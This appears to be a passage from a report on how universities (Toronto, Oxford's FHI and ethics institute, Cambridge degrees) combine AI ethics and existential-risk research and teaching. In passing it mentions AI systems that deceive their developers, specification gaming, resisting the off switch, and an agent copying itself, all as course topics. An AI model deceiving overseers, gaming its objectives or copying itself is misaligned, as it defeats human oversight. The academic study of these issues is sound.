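Her post at Johns Hopkins is evidence that some universities will hire people who work across the fields. But she was already a senior professor with a long record in law and economics, and a postdoc who combined the fields in the same way would take a much larger risk.

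When she left, Toronto lost one of the few people whose publications connected the two fields, much like the bridge authors in the co-authorship data. Her papers include one from 2023 on training AI to judge people's behaviour, the 2024 paper on extremes risks, which McIlraith also co-wrote, and one from 2025 on infrastructure for AI agents, written with Seth Lazar and Alan Chan. The experiments on normative competence are still her projects, and neither of SRI's conferences since 2024 has had a session on the theory.

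Some of the interest in institutions remains. Duvenaud co-wrote a 2025 paper on aligning AI and institutions together, and its lead author, Ryan Lowe, spoke at the Post-AGI workshop. Vold, a philosopher, now co-leads a partnership against racism in AI systems and a US$3.6 million project on whether AI can support people's long-term wellbeing, so SRI still has senior people with broad interests. But Hadfield's version of the problem had a clear place for legal scholars and economists, and when the university split the chair in two, it appointed computer scientists to both positions.

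## Oxford: separate institutes for ethics and existential risk

Oxford kept its two institutes that dealt with AI separate. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied existential risk, the Institute for Ethics in AI works mostly on present harms, and each had its own director, donors and offices. Both belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and they operated at the same time from early 2021 until FHI closed in April 2024. If the two fields do better in separate institutes, at least one of them should have done well at Oxford.

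### FHI's ethicist neighbours

FHI worked with ethicists long before Oxford had an institute for AI ethics. It ran a joint project on human enhancement with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two stayed close until FHI moved out of their shared building in 2021, according to Sandberg.

In 2016, Bostrom and Sandberg published a paper with another Oxford ethicist, Thomas Douglas, about what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories separately discover how to make a virus more dangerous, and each has to decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but their honest estimates differ. Nine laboratories keep quiet, but the tenth overrates the benefits and publishes, so the method becomes public anyway. The more laboratories there are, the more likely one is to get it wrong, so each should give some weight to what the others would decide.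 The argument also applies to companies deciding whether to release a powerful AI model.

These joint projects did not address harm that AI was already doing. FHI came closer with a programme on future technology that began in 2011. Two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that automation might put 47% of jobs at risk, a figure that many people cited and, in Sandberg's view, misunderstood. Another programme at the Oxford Martin School then took over the subject.

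Allan Dafoe started the AI governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2017. Of FHI's researchers, its members had the most in common with AI ethicists. FHI's list of the team's key papers includes work on privacy, on sharing the profits of AI and on requiring researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. The team became the largest at FHI. In 2021, the year the ethics institute opened, it left the university to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became GovAI.

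FHI moved in the same year to Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city. Its new neighbours already agreed with it. They were the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and similar non-profits.

### From the freeze to the closure

The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, though it sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) and for a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Those he asked believed that the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle FHI. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size, and that year it lost the ability to update its website.

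To save the Future of Humanity Institute, senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued the Oxford name. They also asked Open Philanthropy, their largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and told Ough that this was badly received.

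The administrative problems also affected FHI's research. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

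In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that the institute was closing and that the computer on the desk had to be returned. The institute closed on 16 April.

### Competing explanations

FHI's own explanation for its closure is bureaucracy. In his history of the institute, Sandberg calls the last years a "gradual suffocation" and says that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty. In a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted, Bostrom blamed a "pressure to conform", described "a death by bureaucracy", and pointed out that most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers.

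The university has said very little publicly about why it closed FHI. It told several journalists that it regularly considered the best structures for research and had decided, after such consideration, to close the institute. In a statement for *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper *Cherwell*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. It gave no reason in either statement. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said to him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

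Several former staff partly blame FHI. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he went to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough gives small examples, such as staff travelling without risk assessments and the Faculty having to pay monthly charges for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but said he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set FHI back by about a year.

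Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. He writes that FHI did not "invest enough in university politics and sociality" and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he remembers being drawn to FHI by its mixture of serious ideas and play. The informality he enjoyed may have looked like carelessness to an administrator.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's research was poor and perhaps even harmful. Cremer objects to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. For pandemics, that might mean looking at factory farms, where new diseases spread, as well as at better masks. FHI usually replied that such work was worthwhile but unlikely to give a small institute quick results.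 Many AI ethics researchers share Cremer's preference for studying institutions, so the disagreement between the two fields also existed within FHI.

The worst publicity came from an email Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the remark. In January 2023 he learned that Émile Torres had found the email, and published it himself with an apology. The apology said that he repudiated the email completely, and that whether genes contributed to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres took it and the email as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and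 thought the apology sincere, and he returned to work.

Only some of these explanations have documents or dates behind them.

| Suggested cause | Who suggests it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The Faculty's freeze and its refusal to renew contracts | Sandberg, Bostrom | Documented as the way FHI ended; the Faculty's motive is not |
| The university could not cope with managing FHI | The university, according to Bostrom | Second-hand, but Oxford has not contradicted it |
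| FHI handled its host badly | ÓhÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt, and Sandberg in part | First-hand accounts from several people who liked the institute |
| Hostility or jealousy in the Faculty | Some former staff, through Ough | Inferred |
| Bostrom's email | Critics and online commenters | Inferred; the university told Bostrom it played no part |
| The disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, in late 2022 | Ough, as a possible source of annoyance | Inferred |

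The email and Bankman-Fried scandals did not cause the freeze, because both came more than two years after it began. They could still have made it easier to let the contracts lapse. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who was consulted for a review of FHI's position before the email came out said that relations with the university were already highly dysfunctional.

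Most of this account comes from FHI's side. Ough's interviewees were mainly former staff, Bostrom's website hosts the chapter, and the chair of the Faculty from 2018 declined to comment. The best evidence that the Faculty was not simply hostile is the Global Priorities Institute, which did related research for the same Faculty and was still open when Ough's book came out in 2025. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. The Faculty was evidently willing to accept research on the far future, at least in a more conventional form.

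### A team of philosophers

The Faculty set up its other AI institute in the year it froze FHI's hiring. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI* announced seven people, all philosophers:

- John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher from King's College London, as director from October 2020.
- Carissa Véliz, from the Uehiro Centre, and Milo Phillips-Brown, from MIT, as associate professors, each with a fellowship at an Oxford college.
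- Carina Prunkl, from FHI, and Ted Lechterman, from the Hertie School in Berlin, as postdoctoral fellows.
- Two doctoral students.

These posts gave the institute a place in the Faculty that FHI never had. An associate professor with a college fellowship teaches Oxford's undergraduates and would normally expect to stay. FHI's staff had no duty to teach and worked on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered to extend about 30% of them. He considered the short contracts an advantage because FHI could take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. They also meant the Faculty could close FHI by waiting for contracts to end.

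The ethics institute was also easier for philosophers to judge. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Tasioulas, by contrast, wanted AI ethics to rest on the humanities. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), he discussed the institute and a new vacancy for a moral philosopher interested in AI.

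In 2025 the institute moved into the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, for which Schwarzman's gifts had by then reached £185 million. Tasioulas no longer runs the institute. Edward Harcourt, another Oxford philosopher, became director for a 12-month term, and the institute's *Institute team* listed him in that post in August 2026. In the institute's *AI and humanity*, Harcourt asks whether a machine can tell somebody something, or whether telling is partly a relationship between people, like shaking hands.

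Caroline Green, the institute's director of research, leads its Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which brings in researchers from around the world. The programme's *Projects* lists four subjects: creativity, health and social care, "civic AI", and young people's trust in information, the last with the BBC. In March 2025 Green's project on social care brought 150 people to Oxford, including care workers and people who had received care, and a white paper followed. In May the programme held a workshop at Westminster on copyright and how to show where a work came from.

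### Does the ethics institute cover catastrophic risk?

Very little of what the Institute for Ethics in AI has publicised since 2024 deals with catastrophic risk, although its mission includes safety and it hired Prunkl from FHI. It has been the Faculty's main institute for AI since FHI closed.

| Where to look | Work on catastrophic risk, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leadership | None; Harcourt works on human values and what is unique to people, Green on social care |
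| Fellowship projects | None of the four |
| Affiliates | Seth Lazar, a research fellow, who writes about AI safety |
| Events | A lecture by Stuart Russell in February 2025 |
| New laboratory | The Human-Centered AI Lab studies human flourishing, not disasters |

Russell's lecture, which OxTalks lists as "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", was about losing control of AI. Tasioulas and the philosopher Ruth Chang hosted it, and Green also took part. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine should treat this as evidence that it is about to do something people do not want, and let them press it. The idea is of interest to philosophers because a machine that serves everyone's preferences needs some way to weigh one person's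 against another's. It was a good subject for a joint project, but the institute has no current project on it.

Lazar is the best-known affiliate with an interest in both fields. *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI*, a web page by his research group, MINT, lists him as a distinguished research fellow who visited for a term in 2023. He co-wrote *AI safety on whose terms?*, so he would probably bring a critic's view of existential-risk research. Another Oxford talk on OxTalks went further and called the usual accounts of AI risk "anthropocentric, distorted and narrowed". The fellowship and the talk are both ways of engaging with existential-risk research, but neither puts a researcher from that field on the staff.

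The Human-Centered AI Lab, which has no connection with Stanford's HAI, opened within months of FHI's closure. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported that its director was Philipp Koralus, a philosopher in the Faculty, that the Cosmos Institute was paying for it and that it would turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. Its promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI reminded Ough so much of FHI that he guessed Oxford had designed it as a replacement, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy. The lab emphasises flourishing and does not take up FHI's main question of how things could go irreversibly wrong.

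Of the institute's first appointments, only Prunkl came from FHI. Prunkl's paper with Whittlestone on the words "near-term" and "long-term" dates from the year of the move. FHI still counts a 2021 paper led by Prunkl, on requiring AI researchers to discuss the broader effects of their work, among its key papers, although Prunkl had joined the ethics institute by then. Stanford asks applicants for HAI grants for similar statements. Véliz had no FHI post but came from the centre that had been its neighbour. One person's move is a weak link between two institutes, and FHI's freeze made it hard for anyone to move the other way.

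### Where the catastrophic-risk research went

The university said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue FHI's work. Some have, though most of FHI's best-known people now work outside the university.

| People or group | Where they went | Part of the university? |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance team | GovAI, from 2021 | No |
| Toby Ord | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, by late 2024 | Yes |
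| Ord, Fin Moorhouse | Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, by 2025 | No |
| Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm | No |
| Stuart Armstrong | A start-up trying to build safe AI | No |
| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | No |

FHI's main successor inside the university is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which combines technical research with policy analysis to address the risks of advanced AI. Some of the work has thus returned to the Martin School, which funded FHI's first years. The school suits this kind of research better in one respect, because it was set up to work across faculties and can house computer scientists and political scientists without having to class them as philosophers. The school's director, Charles Godfray, sat on the ethics institute's first advisory council,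 according to the Humanities Division's *Institute for Ethics in AI launches Advisory Council and website*. That gives Oxford's two current centres for AI risk and AI ethics a formal link, though not a joint project.

### Did keeping the fields apart protect either of them?

AI ethics has done well at Oxford, but probably not because it had its own institute. The institute's money came from a donor who was funding the humanities as a whole, and its senior staff held ordinary academic posts in the Faculty that hosted them. Nothing suggests that FHI's donors would have given to the ethics institute if FHI had not existed, or that they tried to influence it.

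FHI may also have taken up administrators' time that the rest of the Faculty needed. The people who processed its grants and appointments also worked for the rest of the Faculty, which had fewer staff than FHI. If the university really lacked the capacity to manage FHI, a rich institute can overload shared administrators even when donors pay all its salaries. That partly supports the AI ethics scholars who fear existential-risk money, but the remedy would be for the donor to pay for administrators as well as researchers.

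Separation from ethicists did not protect existential-risk research at Oxford, because the threat to FHI came from its host. FHI could choose its own questions, but it could not hire or spend without the Faculty. Its distance from ordinary academic life shielded its researchers but also left them with few allies at the university when they needed help. At Cambridge, CSER has had to share an institute with a larger centre for three years, and has gained two posts that appear permanent. This comparison has only one institute on each side, and FHI's quarrels with its host might have ended the same way in a shared institute.

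Oxford also produced less joint work on AI than Cambridge, as supporters of shared institutes would predict. It has no equivalent of the Global Politics of AI project, and nobody at Oxford seems to have held posts in both institutes at once, as Haydn Belfield did in CSER and CFI. But the two Oxford institutes overlapped for only about three years, and FHI was shrinking throughout. Before that, FHI had been a partner in CFI, so some of the contact between the two fields at Oxford came through Cambridge.

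## Graduate courses that teach both subjects

Students can mix the two fields more easily than researchers can, because spending a few weeks on the other field's questions will not lose a student a job or a grant. Cambridge has the fullest public record of whether students do this. The university lists seven graduate degrees in its Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), each run by one of the institute's three centres. CFI runs two of the master's degrees, CSER runs one, and CHIA runs a fourth, which trains people to build AI.

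A degree in one centre can cover both fields. Whether it counts as mixed teaching depends on what every student has to study, which varies widely between Cambridge degrees.

### The first version of CFI's MPhil

The nine-month MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) took its first students in October 2023. They had to attend one core module and at least four electives. CFI's *Course Content* describes a core module of eight sessions over four weeks. The module began with the history of AI and whether technology can be free of values, then covered bias, power and whether people should defer to machines on moral matters. The last part included how to prepare for future ethical issues, which could include catastrophic risk, although that was not listed by name.

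The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence offered eight electives in 2023–24.

| Elective | Taught by | Term | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentience and robot rights | Henry Shevlin | Autumn | Neither |
| Gender and AI | Eleanor Drage, Apolline Taillandier | Autumn | AI ethics |
| Ethical considerations in machine learning | Miri Zilka | Autumn | AI ethics |
| Race, Colonialism and AI | Stephen Cave, Kerry McInerney | Autumn | AI ethics |
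| Ethics of AI Prediction | Claire Benn | Spring | AI ethics |
| Evaluation of AI Systems | John Burden | Spring | Both |
| AI Governance: Intelligence Rising | Haydn Belfield, Shahar Avin | Spring | Existential risk |
| Socio-digital design for human-centred AI | Alan Blackwell, Tomasz Hollanek | Spring | AI ethics |

Intelligence Rising was the only module mainly about transformative AI. For three weeks students played a strategy game about how governments and developers might behave as the technology advanced, and in the fourth week they discussed what people can learn from such a game about international governance. Burden's module covered the difficulty of testing ever more capable systems.

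Students choose four of eight electives, giving 70 possible combinations. Of these, 35 leave out Intelligence Rising, and 15 leave out both it and Burden's module. If the timetable allowed it, a student could meet the requirement with the four autumn electives, before either module began.

In the first version of the degree, at most two electives were close to catastrophic risk, so students interested only in that subject had to take their other electives on topics such as gender, design or robot rights. They therefore had to learn some AI ethics, or at least something outside their field, while ethics students could avoid existential risk.

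No elective had teachers from both fields. McInerney and Belfield taught separate modules in different terms, although they were co-chairing the Global Politics of AI project at about this time.

### The version for 2027

In *About the MPhil*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) used to describe the degree as one for students who wanted to specialise "within AI ethics". It invited applicants from gender and race studies and media studies, among other subjects. CFI's description for 2027 entry, *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, is much broader. It mentions safety, evaluation, economics and geopolitics alongside ethics, and its list of welcome backgrounds now includes law and policy.

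CFI groups the subject matter into nine topic areas. "AI Safety and Long-Term Risk" covers alignment, human oversight and existential risk. "Power, Inequality, and Critical Perspectives" covers race, gender and colonialism. A third area, on evaluation, covers both testing what a system can do and measuring bias.

The course requirements have barely changed. The University of Cambridge requires students to take the 12-hour core module and at least four six-hour electives, a minimum of 36 hours of classes. CFI also recommends a technical module on how AI systems work. The core module is still an introduction to AI ethics. The university expects graduates to know about "both near-term impacts and possible longer-term consequences", but this is an aim for the whole degree rather than for any particular module.

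Students build their own "streams" from electives, essay topics and a dissertation. CFI gives three examples: AI safety and governance; ethics, justice and society; and policy and regulation. It stresses that there are no fixed tracks and streams do not correspond exactly to modules.

Suppose the electives for 2027 include four on catastrophic risk and four on justice, and one student attends the first four while another attends the other four. They would share only the 12 hours of the core module, a third of their required classes. CFI does not tie essays to modules, so the first student could write all three pieces of marked work (4,000, 8,000 and up to 12,000 words) about controlling advanced AI, the second could write all three about discrimination, and both would receive the same degree.

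More teaching on safety could lead students to mix the two subjects less. In 2023–24 there were too few electives on advanced AI to fill a student's timetable, and a longer list might make that possible. The list changes every year, however, and a list short on either field would push students towards the other.

The student seminars may mix the fields more than the modules do. They take about 24 hours a year, twice as long as the core module, and every student presents unfinished research there. A student who writes about discrimination has to attend a talk on how to stop an AI agent from copying itself, and can ask questions. CFI also runs debates in which students argue different sides of a current dispute, and "anti-debates" in which they try to reach the truth together. A debate on whether a regulator should put extinction first would require students to learn the other field's arguments,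 though CFI does not list the debate topics.

### CSER's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first taught its own master's degree in October 2025. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024) lets students take it over one year full time or two years part time. CSER's *Course Content* describes an earlier plan, in which one of the two core modules had "Existential Risk Studies" in its title and students needed only two electives. The core modules are now called Fundamentals and Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience, and the University of Cambridge requires four electives.

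Students on CSER's course share more classes than students on CFI's. They all take two core modules totalling 24 hours and another eight hours on methods for thinking systematically about possible futures. The four electives add 24 hours, so over half of the required teaching is shared. The dissertation counts for 50% of the marks, two essays for 20% each, and a short essay on futures methods and a presentation for 5% each.

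The University of Cambridge lists AI as one topic in its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, alongside geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster studies. In *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that one core module would have sessions on gender and risk and on inequalities. Such a session might deal with why floods kill more people in poor districts than in rich ones. Although that is not AI ethics, AI ethics researchers ask the same kind of question about unequal harm from software.

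The University of Cambridge also expects CSER's students to be able to evaluate ideas about catastrophic risk from different ethical points of view. Under the stated requirements, CSER's students must therefore study some questions of justice, while CFI's MPhil students can finish without studying extinction.

The table compares the three degrees, including the part-time one that CFI runs for professionals.

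| | Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (CFI) | Global Risk and Resilience (CSER) | AI Ethics and Society (CFI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 1 year, or 2 part time | 2 years part time |
| Classes that everyone takes | 12 hours, plus students' seminars | 32 hours, plus students' seminars | About 160 hours in Cambridge, plus online sessions |
| Electives | At least four | At least four | None |
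| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words, 50% of marks | Up to 12,000 words, 50% of marks | 15,000 words, 50% of marks |
| Compulsory topic closest to the other field | Preparing for future ethical issues | Gender and inequality in risk | How near- and long-term challenges of AI are related |

### Do the two MPhils share electives?

Neither centre advertises its electives to the other's master's students. Both encourage students to go to lectures and seminars elsewhere in the University, so a student could probably sit in on some of the other centre's classes, but the published requirements don't entitle them to a place.

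Doctoral students have clearer rights to audit modules (attend without being marked). According to the University of Cambridge, those taking CFI's PhD in AI and Society may audit modules from any of ITH's MPhils if their supervisor agrees. The university also lets CSER's doctoral students audit modules from their own centre's MPhil and from other departments. ITH's three PhD programmes share some seminars. These arrangements bring the two fields into contact, but the students have already chosen a thesis topic and a supervisor in one of them.

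Practical obstacles do not seem to explain why the electives are separate. CFI's elective on machine learning in 2023–24 was also a core module for engineering students, and CFI's students had an extra two-hour workshop. The Department of Computer Science and Technology hosted the elective on design. Electives in CFI's and CSER's MPhils are now the same length, and both degrees require four, so the centres could let students swap one for an elective from the other degree without changing anybody's hours.

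CSER has at least considered sharing its teachers. The job description in the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate* (2025) included contributing to other educational programmes and joining ITH's meetings about education. The main duties in the 2026 advertisement for a similar post were all within CSER and its own degree.

### A part-time degree with no electives

CFI's other master's degree, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, comes closest to teaching both subjects. CFI developed it with the University's department for professional and continuing education. Most students keep their jobs while they study, coming to Cambridge for four weeks over two years and attending online sessions in between. Each week in Cambridge includes about 40 hours of teaching, according to the University.

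All students take the same four modules. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, the second module covers privacy, fairness and equality, safety, accountability, human dignity and autonomy, the relationship between AI's near- and long-term challenges, and a comparison of global perspectives. Students must therefore study how the two fields relate, a topic that was also in Cambridge's 2024–25 syllabus.

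It probably receives little time. If the teachers divided the 40 hours equally, each area would get a little under six hours, or about 4% of the teaching in Cambridge over the two years. Adding the hours for safety would double that. The fourth module also introduces methods for studying the future.

CFI advertises the degree mainly as preparation for problems that managers and officials face now, such as surveillance, misinformation and algorithmic bias. The phrase "long-term challenges" could refer to the slow loss of jobs over decades rather than extinction, so the MSt meets the definition of mixed teaching only if its teachers take the phrase to include catastrophic risk.

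At least one guest lecturer is well placed to teach both subjects. LSE's page on Matt Davies describes him as a doctoral student who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, and teaches on the MSt. He is writing a thesis on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that David Duvenaud warns about, and is also interested in Marxism and critical theory. Students may get more from an hour with someone who works on both subjects than from a separate lecture on each.

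The MSt also reaches more people than the MPhil. CFI plans for about 65 students in each MSt cohort, while it listed 27 in the first year of the MPhil. Most MSt students will return to companies and public bodies, where they won't be judged by the standards of either field's journals.

### A week of alignment at Oxford

A course at Oxford shows what a student might learn about AI safety from computer scientists. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher, taught it over five days in October 2025, and Barez (2025), in *AI Safety and Alignment*, set out the programme:

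- **Monday:** the alignment problem, including systems that deceive their developers.
- **Tuesday:** methods of aligning models and testing them.
- **Wednesday:** looking inside models and monitoring what they do.
- **Thursday:** "sociotechnical" questions, namely governance, the economics of transformative AI and security.
- **Friday:** guest speakers, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

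Three of the four days of lectures covered technical alignment and one covered society. The listed topics did not include fairness, discrimination or privacy. Thursday's programme was narrower than the "sociotechnical" research that Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson want, because no listed topic dealt with people turned down by biased systems. None of Friday's four speakers came from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

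The lectures were open to all Oxford students, but Barez expected them to know probability, optimisation, machine learning and programming. A philosopher at the ethics institute would have found much of the week hard to follow. The afternoon laboratory classes were only for students in a doctoral programme on intelligent machines, who also had to write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail.

Some AI ethics would fit into this course without an extra day. Monday's laboratory class partly covered specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose but fails to do what they wanted. Students studied it in grid worlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. The hospital software that treated past spending as a measure of need is a real example. Students who examined both examples would learn the technical idea and see why AI ethics researchers care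 about it.

Judging by their titles, short courses at the other universities also tend to cover only one of the two subjects. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab taught a two-week course on the economics of transformative AI, and Mila's summer school is on responsible AI and human rights.

### What graduates have said and done

Cambridge does not seem to have published, for any of the three degrees, figures on what graduates do next, a list of dissertations or an outside evaluation. CSER's degree is also too new for much information about outcomes, because its first full-time students finished only in 2026.

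The 27 students in the first cohort of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)* described their interests when they arrived. Three mentioned alignment, safety research or extreme risks from AI, and two of those also listed other subjects, such as accountability or religion. Far more students wrote about bias, inequality, regulation or machine consciousness. These descriptions show whom a degree in AI ethics attracted, but they cannot show what the teaching changed. They suggest that most classes in the first year had few people who would argue the existential-risk side.

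The University of Cambridge has published comments from three of these students, presumably chosen to encourage applicants. Jai Patel wrote in May 2024 that the group was building "a common interdisciplinary vocabulary rooted in AI ethics and safety". Patel had found a full-time job at Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models, and partly credited the degree's reputation and contacts. Another MPhil graduate is an AI risk adviser there, according to The Algorithmic Majorities Project's *Meet Our Team*, which introduces a group who met on the course.

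Joseph Fennell's comments are more specific and therefore more useful. Fennell praised the core lectures, Burden's classes on evaluation and the elective on design, but warned applicants that there was little teaching on law or regulation. Fennell arrived interested in both alignment and accountability, having already completed a technical alignment fellowship with a student effective altruism group. The alignment training therefore came from outside the degree, much as in the career path that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe. The degree added evaluation and design.

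Two graduates with jobs at the same government institute are too few to establish a pattern. Both might have gone there without the MPhil, and people who wanted to work in AI safety may have chosen the degree partly for that purpose. Patel expected to wait many years for such a job, so the degree may at least have helped Patel get one sooner.

### How to test whether the teaching works

Dissertations would be the best place to see whether students combine the two fields. They carry half the marks in all three degrees, and students choose the topics. Counting references to each field would be a start, but a student can cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the first paragraph and never use it. Two readers, one from each field, could instead check whether the argument would still stand without the material from the other field. If it would, the dissertation doesn't really draw on both.

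Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results suggest that few published papers would pass, so a course in which a fifth of the dissertations passed would be unusual. A good dissertation could still fail, because one on bias in lending, for example, may not need research on loss of control.

Cambridge already has much of what it would need to measure how students' work changes during these courses. CFI asks MPhil applicants for two writing samples and a research proposal, and the MSt has similar requirements. Readers could compare each student's proposal with what they wrote at the end of the course. A student who arrived with a plan to combine the fields and then carried it out would be little evidence of the teaching's effect.

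A comparison group would help separate the effect of a course from the interests of the people who choose it. The MSt has about four applicants for every place and interviews a shortlist. Researchers could compare the later reading, writing and jobs of applicants who narrowly got a place with those of applicants who narrowly missed one. If an MPhil elective had too many applicants and CFI drew lots for the places, the comparison would be even fairer.

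Students might also learn a lot from the other field without using it in a dissertation. To measure this, an examiner could ask each student to write the strongest case for a view they reject, for example that work on extinction deserves more money than work on bias, or the reverse. Researchers who hold that view would then read the answers, mixed with some written by their own colleagues, and try to pick out the students' work. Answers from students who understood the argument well would be hard to pick out.

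Small classes would limit any of these tests. If three of 27 dissertations drew on both fields one year and eight of 27 did after CFI made a joint module compulsory, the increase could easily be due to chance. CFI would have to keep the same requirement for several years and combine the results, which is difficult in a degree whose electives change every year.
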